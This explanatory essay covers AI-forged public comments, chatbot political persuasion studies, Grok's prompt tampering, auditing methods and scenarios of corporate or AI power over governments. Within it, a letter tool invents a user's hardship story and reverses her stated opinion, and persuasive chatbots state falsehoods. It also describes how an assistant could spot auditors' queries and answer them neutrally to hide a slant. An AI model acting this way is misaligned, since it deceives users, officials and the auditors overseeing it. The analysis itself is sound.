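Software that drafts letters for citizens can also misstate their opinions. In August 2026 a group called Neighbors for Strong Communities texted Californians to say that Paramount might leave the state unless the attorney general, Rob Bonta, settled his lawsuit against the studio's takeover of Warner Bros. Discovery. The group's website offered to help people write to him. Rachel Antell, an archival film producer who opposes the merger, wrote in The Contrarian that she typed in a 14-word message thanking Bonta for working to block the deal. The software drafted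 a letter in her name that urged him to drop his opposition and recalled a painful period of unemployment, which she had never mentioned.

The letters are sent through Influent, an AI company founded by Tanner Kelly, who also co-founded the group. Kelly says the letters are "AI-assisted" and help people tell their own stories. He also says the campaign is independent of Paramount. He wouldn't say who pays for it. Warner Bros. Discovery denied funding the texts, and Paramount had not commented when Antell wrote.

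Her account describes one attempt by an opponent of the merger, so it doesn't show how many people sent letters they disagreed with. Users could read the draft before sending it, and most people who disagreed would presumably have noticed. The invented memory may be the greater danger, because a hurried supporter of the merger might leave it in. Bonta's office would then receive a moving story of hardship that never happened, from a real voter with a real address. This was a letter-writing campaign about a lawsuit, not a formal consultation, but campaigns could use the same software in consultations.

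### The rule that failed in Southern California

In June 2025 the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution in Southern California, considered rules to charge fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. Its board usually gets a handful of public comments on an item, but this time it received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules. The board rejected the rules by seven votes to five. Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the decision.

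Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, took credit for the campaign and said he had used CiviClick, which advertises itself as an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". CiviClick says it did not use AI in this campaign, but its chief executive wouldn't explain how the company had generated the comments or found the people who supposedly sent them. When the agency's staff contacted a small sample of those people, at least three said they had written nothing. Their answers suggest that someone forged some of the messages, but don't show how many or whether AI wrote them.

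The story grew as politicians and lobbyists repeated it. *SB 1159* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill that followed, quotes the bill's author describing "at least 20,000 public comments generated by AI". It also quotes city and county associations, which wrote that "many" of the people contacted had been unaware of the messages. Neither the analysis nor the Los Angeles Times report on the bill names a client who paid Klink.

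A similar campaign targeted the San Francisco Bay Area's air district through a platform called Speak4. The San Francisco Chronicle found ten people who said they had not written the letters sent in their names. A business advocacy group ran the campaign and denied using AI.

Some of the Southern California board members had other reasons to vote no. Janet Nguyen objected to the cost for households. But the vote was close enough that the emails could have changed the result by swaying one or two members. The FCC was already heading towards repeal when the fake comments arrived, and the UK's health department could filter out the bots, but a local board that usually receives five comments has much less protection against 20,000.

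### Are AI companies behind any of this?

None of these cases shows a developer of powerful AI models faking comments. The known sponsors sell broadband and cigarettes, and the others are unidentified. CiviClick, Speak4 and Influent sell AI tools for campaigning, but the reports about them don't identify whose language models they use.

The cases show that an AI developer could afford such a campaign. Broadband for America's whole campaign cost less than Meta spent on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026. A developer would also already have the writing software, and many of the rules that affect it go through consultations. But it would be taking a large risk. If a newspaper caught it inventing citizens to oppose an AI safety rule, the scandal could make the rule more likely to be adopted than if the developer had done nothing.

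Developers are also involved as suppliers. A company that runs its own model for customers can often see that one account is producing thousands of letters to the same board under different names. It could refuse to continue and would lose very little revenue. If it sees the letters and carries on, it shares some of the responsibility, even though another company chose the message.

### California's response

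The air board story led Senator Christopher Cabaldon to introduce SB 1159. Both houses passed the final version without a single vote against it, by 74–0 and 37–0, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026). Governor Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026. GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026) reproduces the text, which makes four main changes:

1. AI systems and robots do not count as a "person" or "member of the public" under California's laws on public records, open meetings and rulemaking. An agency therefore doesn't owe a bot an answer to its records request or three minutes at a school board meeting.
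2. Nobody may knowingly use AI to falsely represent that a real person contacted or appeared before a government agency.
3. Agencies may use certain software tools to check whether AI is present.
4. People may still use AI for their own dealings with government, provided that the volume and frequency are reasonably consistent with ordinary participation by one person.

The ban covers forgery only if the forger uses AI, which the law defines as a system that infers from its input how to generate outputs. A mail merge doesn't do that, so someone who used one to put 12,000 names on five templates might not break this particular law. A letter like the one Influent drafted for Antell may also fall outside the ban, because the person who sends it really has contacted the official. The section containing the ban sets no penalty of its own. CiviClick supports the law and says its platform already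 complies, so the law may not change much about how the company works.

A more basic limit of the software tools is that they don't have to check text, although most public comments are text. SB 1159 relies on tools that California's AI Transparency Act makes large AI developers provide. According to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.2*, such a tool must be able to check images, video and audio made by the developer's own systems. Another bill, SB 1000, proposed amending that act in 2026. Unless it added text, the tools could not help expose a fake letter, though they could help expose a fake speaker on a video call.

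Two civil liberties groups, Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition, opposed SB 1159. They argued that officials can't tell who used AI without questioning people about their comments, which could discourage people from commenting. They also argued that an agency might label an awkward request as AI to ignore it, and that agencies already have remedies for fraudulent bulk mail, which is an old problem. The committee's analysts were unsure what the law would change, since no California agency had been treating AI systems as people. They persuaded Cabaldon to add the ban on impersonation and the protection for people's own use of AI.

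### Checking that a commenter is real

The UK's health department caught the bots partly because their operator was careless. Someone who varied the wording, slowed the pace and sent each response from a different internet address would have been harder to catch. Local councils often have no specialist screening, so they would find it even harder to detect such a campaign.

For most purposes, though, officials need to know whether the person named on a comment exists and agrees with it, not whether AI wrote it. Contacting a small random sample of senders can help them find out. Suppose that 10% of 20,000 emails are forged and an agency reaches 30 randomly chosen senders by phone. It would have about a 96% chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) of finding at least one forgery. It would need a larger sample to estimate the share of forgeries accurately, and the results would be misleading if people named on forged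 emails were harder to reach than real senders.

Agencies could also make everyone prove their identity before commenting. This would stop most forged names, but some honest people would give up, and others have good reasons to stay anonymous. An employee, for example, may want to criticise her employer's plans. California's open-meetings law lets people comment under an alias. The Bay Area air district has indicated that it may replace email with a website for comments, which would let it screen submissions as they arrive.

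Officials can also be too suspicious. A European Commission tax official said that thousands of mostly anonymous responses opposing higher tobacco taxes were probably coordinated, according to Tobacco Reporter's *EU Suspects ‘Coordinated’ Interference in Tobacco Tax Feedback*. Some seemed to impersonate public health experts, which is hard to explain innocently. But The Critic, a British magazine, argued that 18,480 responses is not many for a tax that would affect tens of millions of people, and that an EU consultation on daylight saving time drew 4.6 million in 2018. People who smoke or vape have a real interest in the tax, and their comments aren't fake just because the industry agrees with them or told them where to send their views.

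### When citizens use AI themselves

Machine-written comments can also bring in people whom officials would otherwise never hear from. Many people find a 200-page proposal impossible to answer, and AI can explain it and help them draft a reply. According to the California committee's analysis, this help may be especially valuable for people with disabilities. The First Amendment Coalition gives the example of reporters and researchers who use AI to send records requests to many agencies at once.

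Hannah and Paul George, a couple in Kent, England, built a service called Objector after spending hundreds of hours fighting plans to turn a building near their home into a mosque. The service scans a planning application, ranks possible grounds for objection and writes the letter. Residents who can't afford a planning lawyer can use it to challenge developers who have them. But it also makes it easier to object to new homes. People who need those homes but don't yet live nearby are unlikely to write in, so more participation doesn't always make the comments more representative.

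Machine-written messages also make more work for officials, even when every sender is genuine. The vice mayor of Vacaville, California, says AI-generated records requests are slowing the city's replies to other people.

Officials can use AI to keep up with large numbers of responses. The British government has tested a tool called Consult on tens of thousands of responses to an independent review. *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, the government's announcement, reports that the tool sorted the responses into themes in about two hours for £240, and that experts then took 22 hours to check the results. The tool's sorting matched that of at least one of two groups of human experts almost 83% of the time, while the two groups matched each other only 55% of the time. The comparison favours the tool, because it had two chances to match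 and each human group had only one.

Sorting by theme could also limit the effect of a flood of comments, because 10,000 rewordings of one argument would all end up under the same heading. That protection disappears if officials then report how many responses each theme received.

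## Can whoever runs a chatbot shift its users' political views?

Fake comments mislead officials about what the public wants, but a chatbot might change what people want by talking to them. Part of this power is skill at arguing, which is available to anyone who can rent or download a persuasive model. A campaign, for example, can tell one to promote its candidate. A company that runs a popular assistant also has the power to decide which facts to include in its answers, which to leave out and which opinions to treat as neutral.

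Researchers have measured the skill at arguing much more thoroughly. The worry about companies depends more on control of the assistant.

### How well chatbots argue

The largest experiments are in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*. In them, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. Each person rated their agreement with a statement out of 100, chatted for an average of nine minutes with a model instructed to persuade them to agree, and then rated their agreement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

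Across versions of the experiment, people's views moved by an average of 9.4 points. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message from the same model. Larger models were more persuasive, but each tenfold increase in the computing used to train them added only about 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed in persuasiveness by 3.5 points because OpenAI had refined them differently after their initial training.

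Personal information about the user added less than half a point. This counts against the argument in the 2023 survey that AI would gain much of its persuasive power by tailoring messages to individuals. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked best. Each extra checkable claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points.

Many of the chatbots' claims were inaccurate, though. Across the experiments, 81% of claims were accurate, but for the more persuasive version of GPT-4o the share fell from 78% to 62% when it was told to give facts. When every setting was chosen for persuasion, the estimated shift in users' views was 15.9 points, and about 30% of the claims were inaccurate.

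The persuasion doesn't seem to come from the falsehoods. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive. David Rand, a senior author, suspects that a model asked for more and more facts eventually runs out of true ones (Waldron 2026, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*). A true and relevant fact gives people a reason they can weigh, so much of this persuasion is honest. But people can't properly weigh a false claim unless they know it is false, and a one-sided list of true facts can also mislead.

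In a study published in Nature in 2025, Lin and colleagues tested whether chatbots could change voters' support for candidates. Two months before the 2024 US election, they had 2,306 Americans talk to a chatbot that promoted either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Waldron reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while the pro-Trump one moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, the chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points.

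Chatbots promoting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, although they were instructed to stick to facts. About a third of the persuasive effect remained after a month, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a Nature commentary by Vargiu and Nai (2025).

### Against champion debaters and professional canvassers

These results don't show whether a good human persuader would have done just as well. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and 19 professional canvassers. The debaters picked the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

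| Persuader | Shift in agreement, in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly recruited people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers from an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | about 13 |

None of the 275 people in the first two studies, which did not include the canvassers, had a larger estimated effect than the AI average. The coaching showed debaters what the AI would have written in their place, but the improvement in their scores could be due to chance.

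The AI won largely by writing more. It sent 294 words almost instantly, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the models had to write short messages at human speed, they only tied with the coached debaters. Someone who is persuasive in person, or whom the listener already trusts, might also do better than these strangers typing in a chat window.

In a separate test, participants could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a chat about something else, talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence and talking to a canvasser raised it by 7 pence.

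Among people surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on political opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, nor was any effect on donations. Still, 1.9 points is a surprising amount to remain after one conversation of about 14 minutes.

Participants were also bad at spotting falsehoods. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether people thought their partner had lied or made things up. Users' own judgment therefore gives them little protection against an inaccurate chatbot, and accuracy depends mostly on whoever builds and instructs the model.

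### Voters can close the window

The researchers paid people to take part, and most voters wouldn't spend 14 minutes arguing about policy with a campaign's chatbot. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) separates receiving a political message from accepting it. It concludes that chatbots probably did not yet pose a substantial persuasion threat to democracies, because campaigns had trouble getting enough voters to talk to the chatbots. It predicts that the risk will grow as more people use chatbots.

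Voters in an election also encounter rival advertisements, news reports and friends' opinions, whereas most of these experiments tested one persuader without opposition. Vargiu and Nai put the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point. An experimental shift of 10 points on an opinion scale doesn't mean that 10% of voters would change their vote.

A made-up example shows why reach matters so much. Suppose a campaign's chatbot moves each person it talks to by 10 points, but only 2% of voters are willing to talk to it. Average opinion across the electorate moves by

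0.02 × 10 = 0.2 points,

and most of that may fade before polling day. Now suppose half of all voters use an assistant that shifts them by only half a point on the same issue. The average moves by

0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 points,

and the assistant can renew the effect each time people come back. A mild slant in a popular assistant could therefore matter more than a brilliant persuader that hardly anyone wants to talk to. Nobody has shown how large the effect of such a slant would be over months of ordinary use.

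### Opinions that come with the help

A writing assistant can influence people's opinions even when they aren't expecting a political argument. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one answer. The assistant affected both what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

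*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two experiments in which a total of 2,582 people wrote about social issues while an assistant suggested biased ways to finish their sentences. Their attitudes moved towards the assistant's position by almost half a point on a five-point scale, according to Science News Explores' *Sneaky*, and about three quarters thought the suggestions were balanced. Warning people about the bias didn't prevent the shift.

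Users may not correct an AI-written draft that misrepresents them. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), researchers asked 1,501 British adults to edit AI-written versions of their political opinions until each one reflected what they thought. The participants edited only 23% of them. Some drafts were probably accurate already, but the result makes it plausible that people would send officials letters containing opinions or details that came from the software.

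An assistant can also affect opinions without instructions to persuade anyone. *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment in which accurate AI summaries of historical events, written in response to neutral questions, shifted readers' views. The researchers attributed the shift to biases the models picked up in training, according to AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias*.

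This kind of influence has limits. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) tested chatbots that framed their arguments around political values. Among its 336 participants, moderates seemed easier to convince, while some people with more extreme views may have become more entrenched when the chatbot disagreed with them. An owner who pushed too hard could therefore alienate the users it wanted to persuade.

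### Grok in 2025

Researchers chose the bias in these experiments, but someone inside a company can also choose it, as happened with Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI and built into his social network X.

In February 2025, users found that Grok's system prompt included an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI executive blamed an employee who had made the change without approval, and the company reversed it.

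On 14 May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that when asked to confirm a baseball player's salary, it replied by discussing attacks on white farmers. xAI said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes xAI's admission that the change had "circumvented" its review process. xAI's statement did not name the person responsible. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that the company promised extra checks on prompt changes and said it would publish its system prompts.

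In July, Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. xAI apologised and blamed an update that had been live for 16 hours and had made Grok echo extremist posts by X users. Days later, users noticed that a new version, Grok 4, sometimes searched for Musk's own posts before answering contentious questions, such as whom to support in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. xAI said the model had no opinion of its own and so looked for what xAI or Musk had said. The company changed the model's instructions to stop this. If that explanation is right, an owner's views can end up in a chatbot's answers without anyone asking for it.

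Musk also intervened openly. According to the New York Times, a user complained in July that Grok had named polarisation driven by misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Musk apologised for the "idiotic response" and promised to fix it in the morning. The next day, Grok's answer was low birth rates, a long-standing concern of Musk's.

That exchange is better evidence of an owner steering political answers than the May incident, which xAI says happened because an employee broke the rules. But the exchange doesn't show that anyone changed their mind, or that Musk meant to mislead people. He has long complained that AI models lean left, and he may have thought he was correcting a bias.

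### How far assistants lean

Musk's complaint has some support. Political scientists Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) showed 10,007 Americans responses from 24 models to 30 political questions. Participants, even Democrats, saw nearly all the leading models as left-leaning. They perceived less slant when the researchers prompted the models to be neutral.

*Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) similarly summarizes more recent work as showing that most larger models lean slightly left on average. The lean varies by issue, so the same model may take a more right-wing position on immigration and a more left-wing one on reproductive rights. Because opposite slants cancel out in an average, a model with a small average lean can still have large slants on individual issues.

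The companies report milder results for their own products. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers showed any sign of political bias. Most conversations aren't about politics, which keeps that figure low. A month later, Anthropic published a test that gave models matching requests from the left and the right and compared how well they answered each. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95% for even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro 97%, Grok 4 96%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. Anthropic used one of its own models as the main grader, but released the test so that others could repeat it.

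These methods measure different things. An answer can be accurate and still look slanted to people who dislike the facts, and a model can treat both sides equally when one of them is wrong. None of the methods shows why a model leans as it does. A slight left lean could come from the text the model learned from, the people who rated its answers during training, or a deliberate decision. If the same lean appears in the products of rival companies whose owners have different politics, it is more likely to be a shared accident of training than a deliberate decision.

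### Could outsiders catch a small, deliberate bias?

People noticed the May change to Grok within hours because it put South African politics into answers about sport. An instruction to mention the costs of a tax slightly more often than its benefits would have attracted much less attention, because each answer could be accurate and reasonable on its own.

Counting slanted answers is the easy part. Suppose an auditor classifies each answer by whether it leans towards one side, and normally half of them do. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change of size *d* between two versions of an assistant, at the usual standard of statistical significance, the auditor needs about

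*n* ≈ 4/*d*²

answers from each version. A jump of 10 percentage points takes about 400 answers and a change of two points takes about 10,000. Software can collect that many cheaply, provided the questions vary enough to stand for the whole topic.

In 2025, The New York Times put a standard set of political questions to successive versions of Grok. By July, the answers to more than half of the questions had moved to the right, while about a third, mostly on social issues, had moved to the left. The method worked partly because xAI had published Grok's prompts, so reporters could connect changes in the answers to changes in the instructions.

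A careful company could make a slant much harder to detect by applying it only in one region, only to undecided users, or only in the week before a vote. It could also recognise an auditor's stream of similar questions and answer those neutrally. Published prompts would not reveal a preference that the company had trained into the model or added by amplifying particular neurons, as in the advertising scheme described earlier. Outsiders would also have to test the right subject, because a company that cared about one obscure clause in a bill could slant only the answers about that clause.

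Even a well-measured change doesn't prove intent, since an ordinary update can shift a model's politics by accident. An adequate audit would need both the answers and the company's records:

- Tests from many ordinary-looking accounts on the consumer product, repeated at unannounced times.
- Real conversations that users agree to donate, which a company can't tell apart from the rest of its traffic.
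- A tamper-proof log of every change to the system prompt, with the name of whoever approved it.
- The instructions given to human raters, the reward signals used in training, and the company's own test results on political topics.

Auditors would also have to choose what to compare the answers with, because people disagree about what counts as neutral. They could avoid much of that dispute by looking for unexplained changes over time, or for differences between how the company says its assistant behaves and how the assistant actually behaves.

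### Would rival assistants limit the damage?

A sceptic can accept these experiments and still doubt that any one owner could move public opinion much, because campaign persuasion is usually weak, the effects of a single conversation fade, and voters have many other sources of information. A user who distrusts Grok can ask ChatGPT or Claude, and a company caught slanting its answers would lose customers to its rivals. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that AI could also spread influence more evenly if cheap persuasion helped small charities and activists compete with richer opponents. Companies have no monopoly on persuasive AI, since researchers in the 2025 experiments made a small downloadable model as persuasive as an older version of GPT-4o.

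These are good reasons to doubt that one company could decide an election this way. They are weaker if users don't notice the slant, as most of the book buyers didn't. Competition may also encourage slant instead of correcting it, if conservatives and liberals each choose the assistant that agrees with them. Each company would then have less power over the whole electorate but more over its own users, who would rarely see a rival's answer.

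Competition between AI suppliers offers the least protection when they share an interest. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that even if every campaign had equal access to the best AI, the suppliers could tilt a debate by choosing which positions their models will argue for. On most issues, the suppliers have different politics or none. But AI regulation affects them all, even if they don't always want the same rules.

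None of the experiments and incidents described here shows a company using its assistant to influence AI regulation. In the experiments, researchers chose the topics and wrote the instructions. The Grok incidents were about South Africa, antisemitism, the Middle East and Musk.

The possibility is easier to test than most, because AI companies have taken public positions on particular bills. An auditor could ask company A's assistant and several rivals' assistants whether various AI bills are good ideas, then ask the same about bills on medicines or banking, where the companies have less at stake. If *A* and *R* are the percentages of answers that take company A's side on the AI bills, or the pro-industry side on the others, the suspicious part is

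(*A*ᴬᴵ − *R*ᴬᴵ) − (*A*ᵒᵗʰᵉʳ − *R*ᵒᵗʰᵉʳ).

Suppose that on AI bills, 56% of answers from company A's assistant favour the company's position, compared with 50% of answers from rivals' assistants. On other bills, the figures are 52% and 50%. Company A's assistant is then four points more favourable to the company's position on AI bills than its general attitude to regulation would predict. Detecting a gap of that size would take about 4,900 answers for each of the four percentages.

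A positive result wouldn't show that a company had instructed its model to promote its opinions, since the model might have picked them up from the company's blog posts during training. The test would also miss a slant that all the companies shared, such as leaving out the case for a rule that none of them wanted. Finding that would require comparing the answers with what independent experts and the bill's supporters think a fair summary should include.

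## Could companies come to dominate politics rather than influence it?

A company that slanted its assistant's answers about an AI bill would be influencing politics, but legislators could still pass the bill. The third claim in the 2023 passage is a warning about something stronger, unprecedented corporate control over the political system. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set achievable goals that aren't a foregone conclusion, and then reliably achieve them. By that standard, a company dominates politics if it nearly always gets the laws it wants, even when voters, officials and other industries oppose it, and influences politics if it gets them only sometimes.

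AI companies are a long way from dominating politics. Large technology companies wanted a ban on state AI laws, but the Senate rejected it, and the industry's election spending didn't make AI popular. The worry about domination therefore depends on something changing. In the most developed arguments, that change comes when AI does much of the work that people do now.

### Why governments might need citizens less

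The argument has four premises:

1. Governments heed citizens partly because they need their labour, taxes and cooperation.
2. AI will replace much of what citizens provide.
3. Governments that need citizens less will heed them less.
4. The companies that own the AI will gain the power that citizens lose.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) explain in detail how governments could come to need people less. They point out that states serve their citizens partly because citizens vote, but also because states can't function without them. Tax offices rely on most people paying without a fight, and even a dictator needs police officers who will follow orders. A state that needs skilled workers has to build schools. They argue that the need for skilled workers helped South Korea and Taiwan become democracies.

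Companies could come to dominate politics without anyone planning it. A company replaces staff with AI because its competitors do, and a government automates its offices to save money or keep up with other countries. Companies then use their growing profits to influence policy, which brings more profits. Attempts to protect people can also backfire. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, it prevents poverty, but citizens then rely on the government for money and it no longer relies on their taxes.

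Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, make a similar argument by comparing AI to oil. Many countries with valuable natural resources neglect their people, a pattern economists call the resource curse. A ruler who can pay for everything by selling oil gets little extra revenue from educating the population. Drago and Laine expect governments and companies that get their revenue from AI to have the same incentive to neglect people.

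A made-up example shows how the incentive works. Suppose that schooling a child costs the government $100,000 and raises the child's lifetime earnings by $500,000. At a tax rate of 25%, the government gets back

0.25 × $500,000 = $125,000,

a gain of $25,000. If competition from AI halves the benefit of schooling to $250,000, the government gets back only $62,500 and loses $37,500 on every child. It may still pay for schools because voters want them, but it no longer has a financial reason to.

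### How much governments rely on taxing work

Governments do rely heavily on wages. According to the US Treasury, individual income taxes provided about 51% of federal revenue in the 2025 fiscal year, payroll taxes about 33% and corporate income taxes about 9%. Payroll taxes fall almost entirely on earnings. Wages also make up roughly 65% of the income that Americans report on their individual tax returns. If they bear a proportionate share of the income tax, then taxes on work provide about

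33% + (0.65 × 51%) ≈ 66%

of federal revenue. This is a rough estimate, because the government taxes wages and investment income at different rates. For comparison, Drago and Laine report that oil provides about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia.

It is much less certain that AI will replace these wages. Kulveit and colleagues note that labour's share of US national income has stayed at around 60% for over a century, even as mass electricity and computers arrived. They argue that AI is different because earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people free to do others, whereas AI could do those too. Drago and Laine expect companies to begin by hiring fewer junior office workers, but accept that regulation, unions and the difficulty of automating physical work could slow the change.

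### Would governments stop listening?

Pensioners are a good counterexample to the idea that political power comes from work. They do little paid work and rarely serve in the army, yet politicians in most democracies are afraid to cut their pensions. They have this power because they vote. A defender of this idea could reply that the system protects pensioners because it still needs their working children and grandchildren. That may be true, but a group can still keep its influence for decades after the economy stops needing its labour.

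Evidence from oil states is mixed too. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Each country had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s, so neither resource income nor the lack of democracy explains the difference.

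Eibl and Hertog argue that autocrats in countries like Oman built welfare states because they feared revolt. Drago and Laine answer that a ruler with AI surveillance and cheap drones would have less to fear. But they also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, while those that were already quite democratic did not. If AI has similar effects, the countries with the strongest elections and courts should be the safest. Some political scientists doubt that oil harms democracy at all. Haber and Menaldo (2011) followed countries over many decades and found that resource wealth did not generally make them more authoritarian.

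The philosopher Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects more broadly to gradual scenarios like the one Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which harmful changes reinforce one another but almost nobody fights back. Jedlička finds this lack of resistance implausible because people react to what they think is coming, often before it arrives. The local votes against data centres in America are an early example. Such opposition could change the outcome, but it could also fail. Kulveit and colleagues say that countries which restrict AI to protect their citizens may fall behind those that don't, so a successful protest in one country might not be enough.

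### Who would gain the power that citizens lose?

If citizens lose power, the companies that own the AI won't necessarily gain it. Kulveit and colleagues worry as much about power passing to the AI systems. An owner who can't follow thousands of fast, complex decisions may have only formal control. Kulveit and colleagues also cite Beren Millidge's argument that owning the most valuable assets doesn't guarantee lasting power. English aristocrats owned most of the land before the industrial revolution and still lost influence to factory owners.

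The comparison with oil also suggests that governments, rather than companies, would seize the benefits of AI, because rulers control the oil in most oil states. American companies found Saudi Arabia's oil, for example, but the Saudi government had taken full ownership of it by 1980. Drago and Laine think AI companies could become extremely powerful by selling every other business a replacement for its workers. But to keep that power, they would need something that governments could neither take nor replace.

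### Power that needs no lobbyists

A company can influence a government without lobbying if the government or the economy depends on it. Political scientists call this structural power. In *Politics and Markets* (1977), Charles Lindblom argued that officials look after businesses without being asked, because voters blame officials when businesses stop investing.

A company can use this power by choosing where to build. Virginia has the world's largest cluster of data centres, and it gave up $928 million in the 2023 fiscal year through a sales tax exemption for them, according to the state legislature's audit commission. But this leverage is strongest before construction starts. Once a company has filled a building with chips, moving is expensive and the state can bargain harder.

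Another way is to withhold a service that a government depends on. In September 2022, Elon Musk, a private citizen, blocked a Ukrainian attack on the Russian fleet in Crimea by refusing an emergency request to extend his Starlink satellite internet there. But companies can depend on governments too. In June 2025, after Trump threatened to cancel Musk's government contracts, Musk said he would retire the Dragon spacecraft that NASA uses to reach the International Space Station, but he backed down within hours.

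### How few suppliers there are

AI depends on a few companies at every stage. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures most of those chips. Nvidia designs most of the chips used for AI. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together had about 63% of the world cloud computing market in the third quarter of 2025, according to Synergy Research Group.

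The market for models is concentrated too. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated in late 2025 that Anthropic had 40% of business spending on access to language models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Economists often measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding up the results:

40² + 27² + 21² = 2,770.

The remaining companies would add at most 144. Under the 2023 American merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800. But Menlo also estimated that OpenAI's share had been 50% two years earlier, so a company that dominates this market may not do so for long.

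In summer 2025, the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Soon afterwards, OpenAI and Anthropic offered their assistants to federal agencies for $1, and Google charged 47 cents. These prices save taxpayers money, but they also get officials used to a product whose price may rise later.

The $800 million maximum for the four Pentagon contracts is only about 0.1% of one year's defence budget. The suppliers' leverage depends more on how quickly the government could replace them. Suppose losing a model would cost an agency $20 million a month. The agency would lose about $10 million if it could switch to another model in two weeks, but $360 million if switching took 18 months. In the second case, the supplier could demand a great deal before the agency would be better off leaving.

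### When Anthropic refused the Pentagon

A dispute in early 2026 tested this kind of leverage. Anthropic says it was the first developer of advanced AI to put its models on the US government's classified networks. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted the company to allow any lawful use of the models, but Anthropic refused to let them be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons.

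The Pentagon threatened to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which would keep it out of defence work. It also threatened to compel the company's cooperation under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pointed out that these threats contradicted each other, since one treated the company's AI as dangerous and the other as essential.

On 27 February, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products but gave the Pentagon and some others up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the supply-chain label the same day. Within hours, OpenAI said it had agreed to supply its models for classified use.

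Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably retaliation for the company's public criticism. In April, an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation while it considered the case.

The dispute counts against the idea that AI companies already dominate the US government. Anthropic said no to one customer, faced a government-wide ban within days, and needed a court to protect it. A competitor was ready to take its place. Still, the six-month phase-out suggests that the Pentagon couldn't stop using Claude immediately. Anthropic also didn't give in, and it was still on good enough terms with the White House to sign Trump's safety accord in September.

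The case also shows that a company's power to refuse can protect citizens, here from surveillance by their own government. But nobody elected Anthropic to decide what the military may do, and another company might use the same power to protect its profits.

### What governments and rivals can still do

Governments can control a company by fining it, withdrawing its licences, blocking its exports, breaking it up or arresting its executives. In September 2026, an official at the US Federal Trade Commission confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. Since August, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model, restrict or recall it, and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. But a government that depends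 on a model may be reluctant to recall it.

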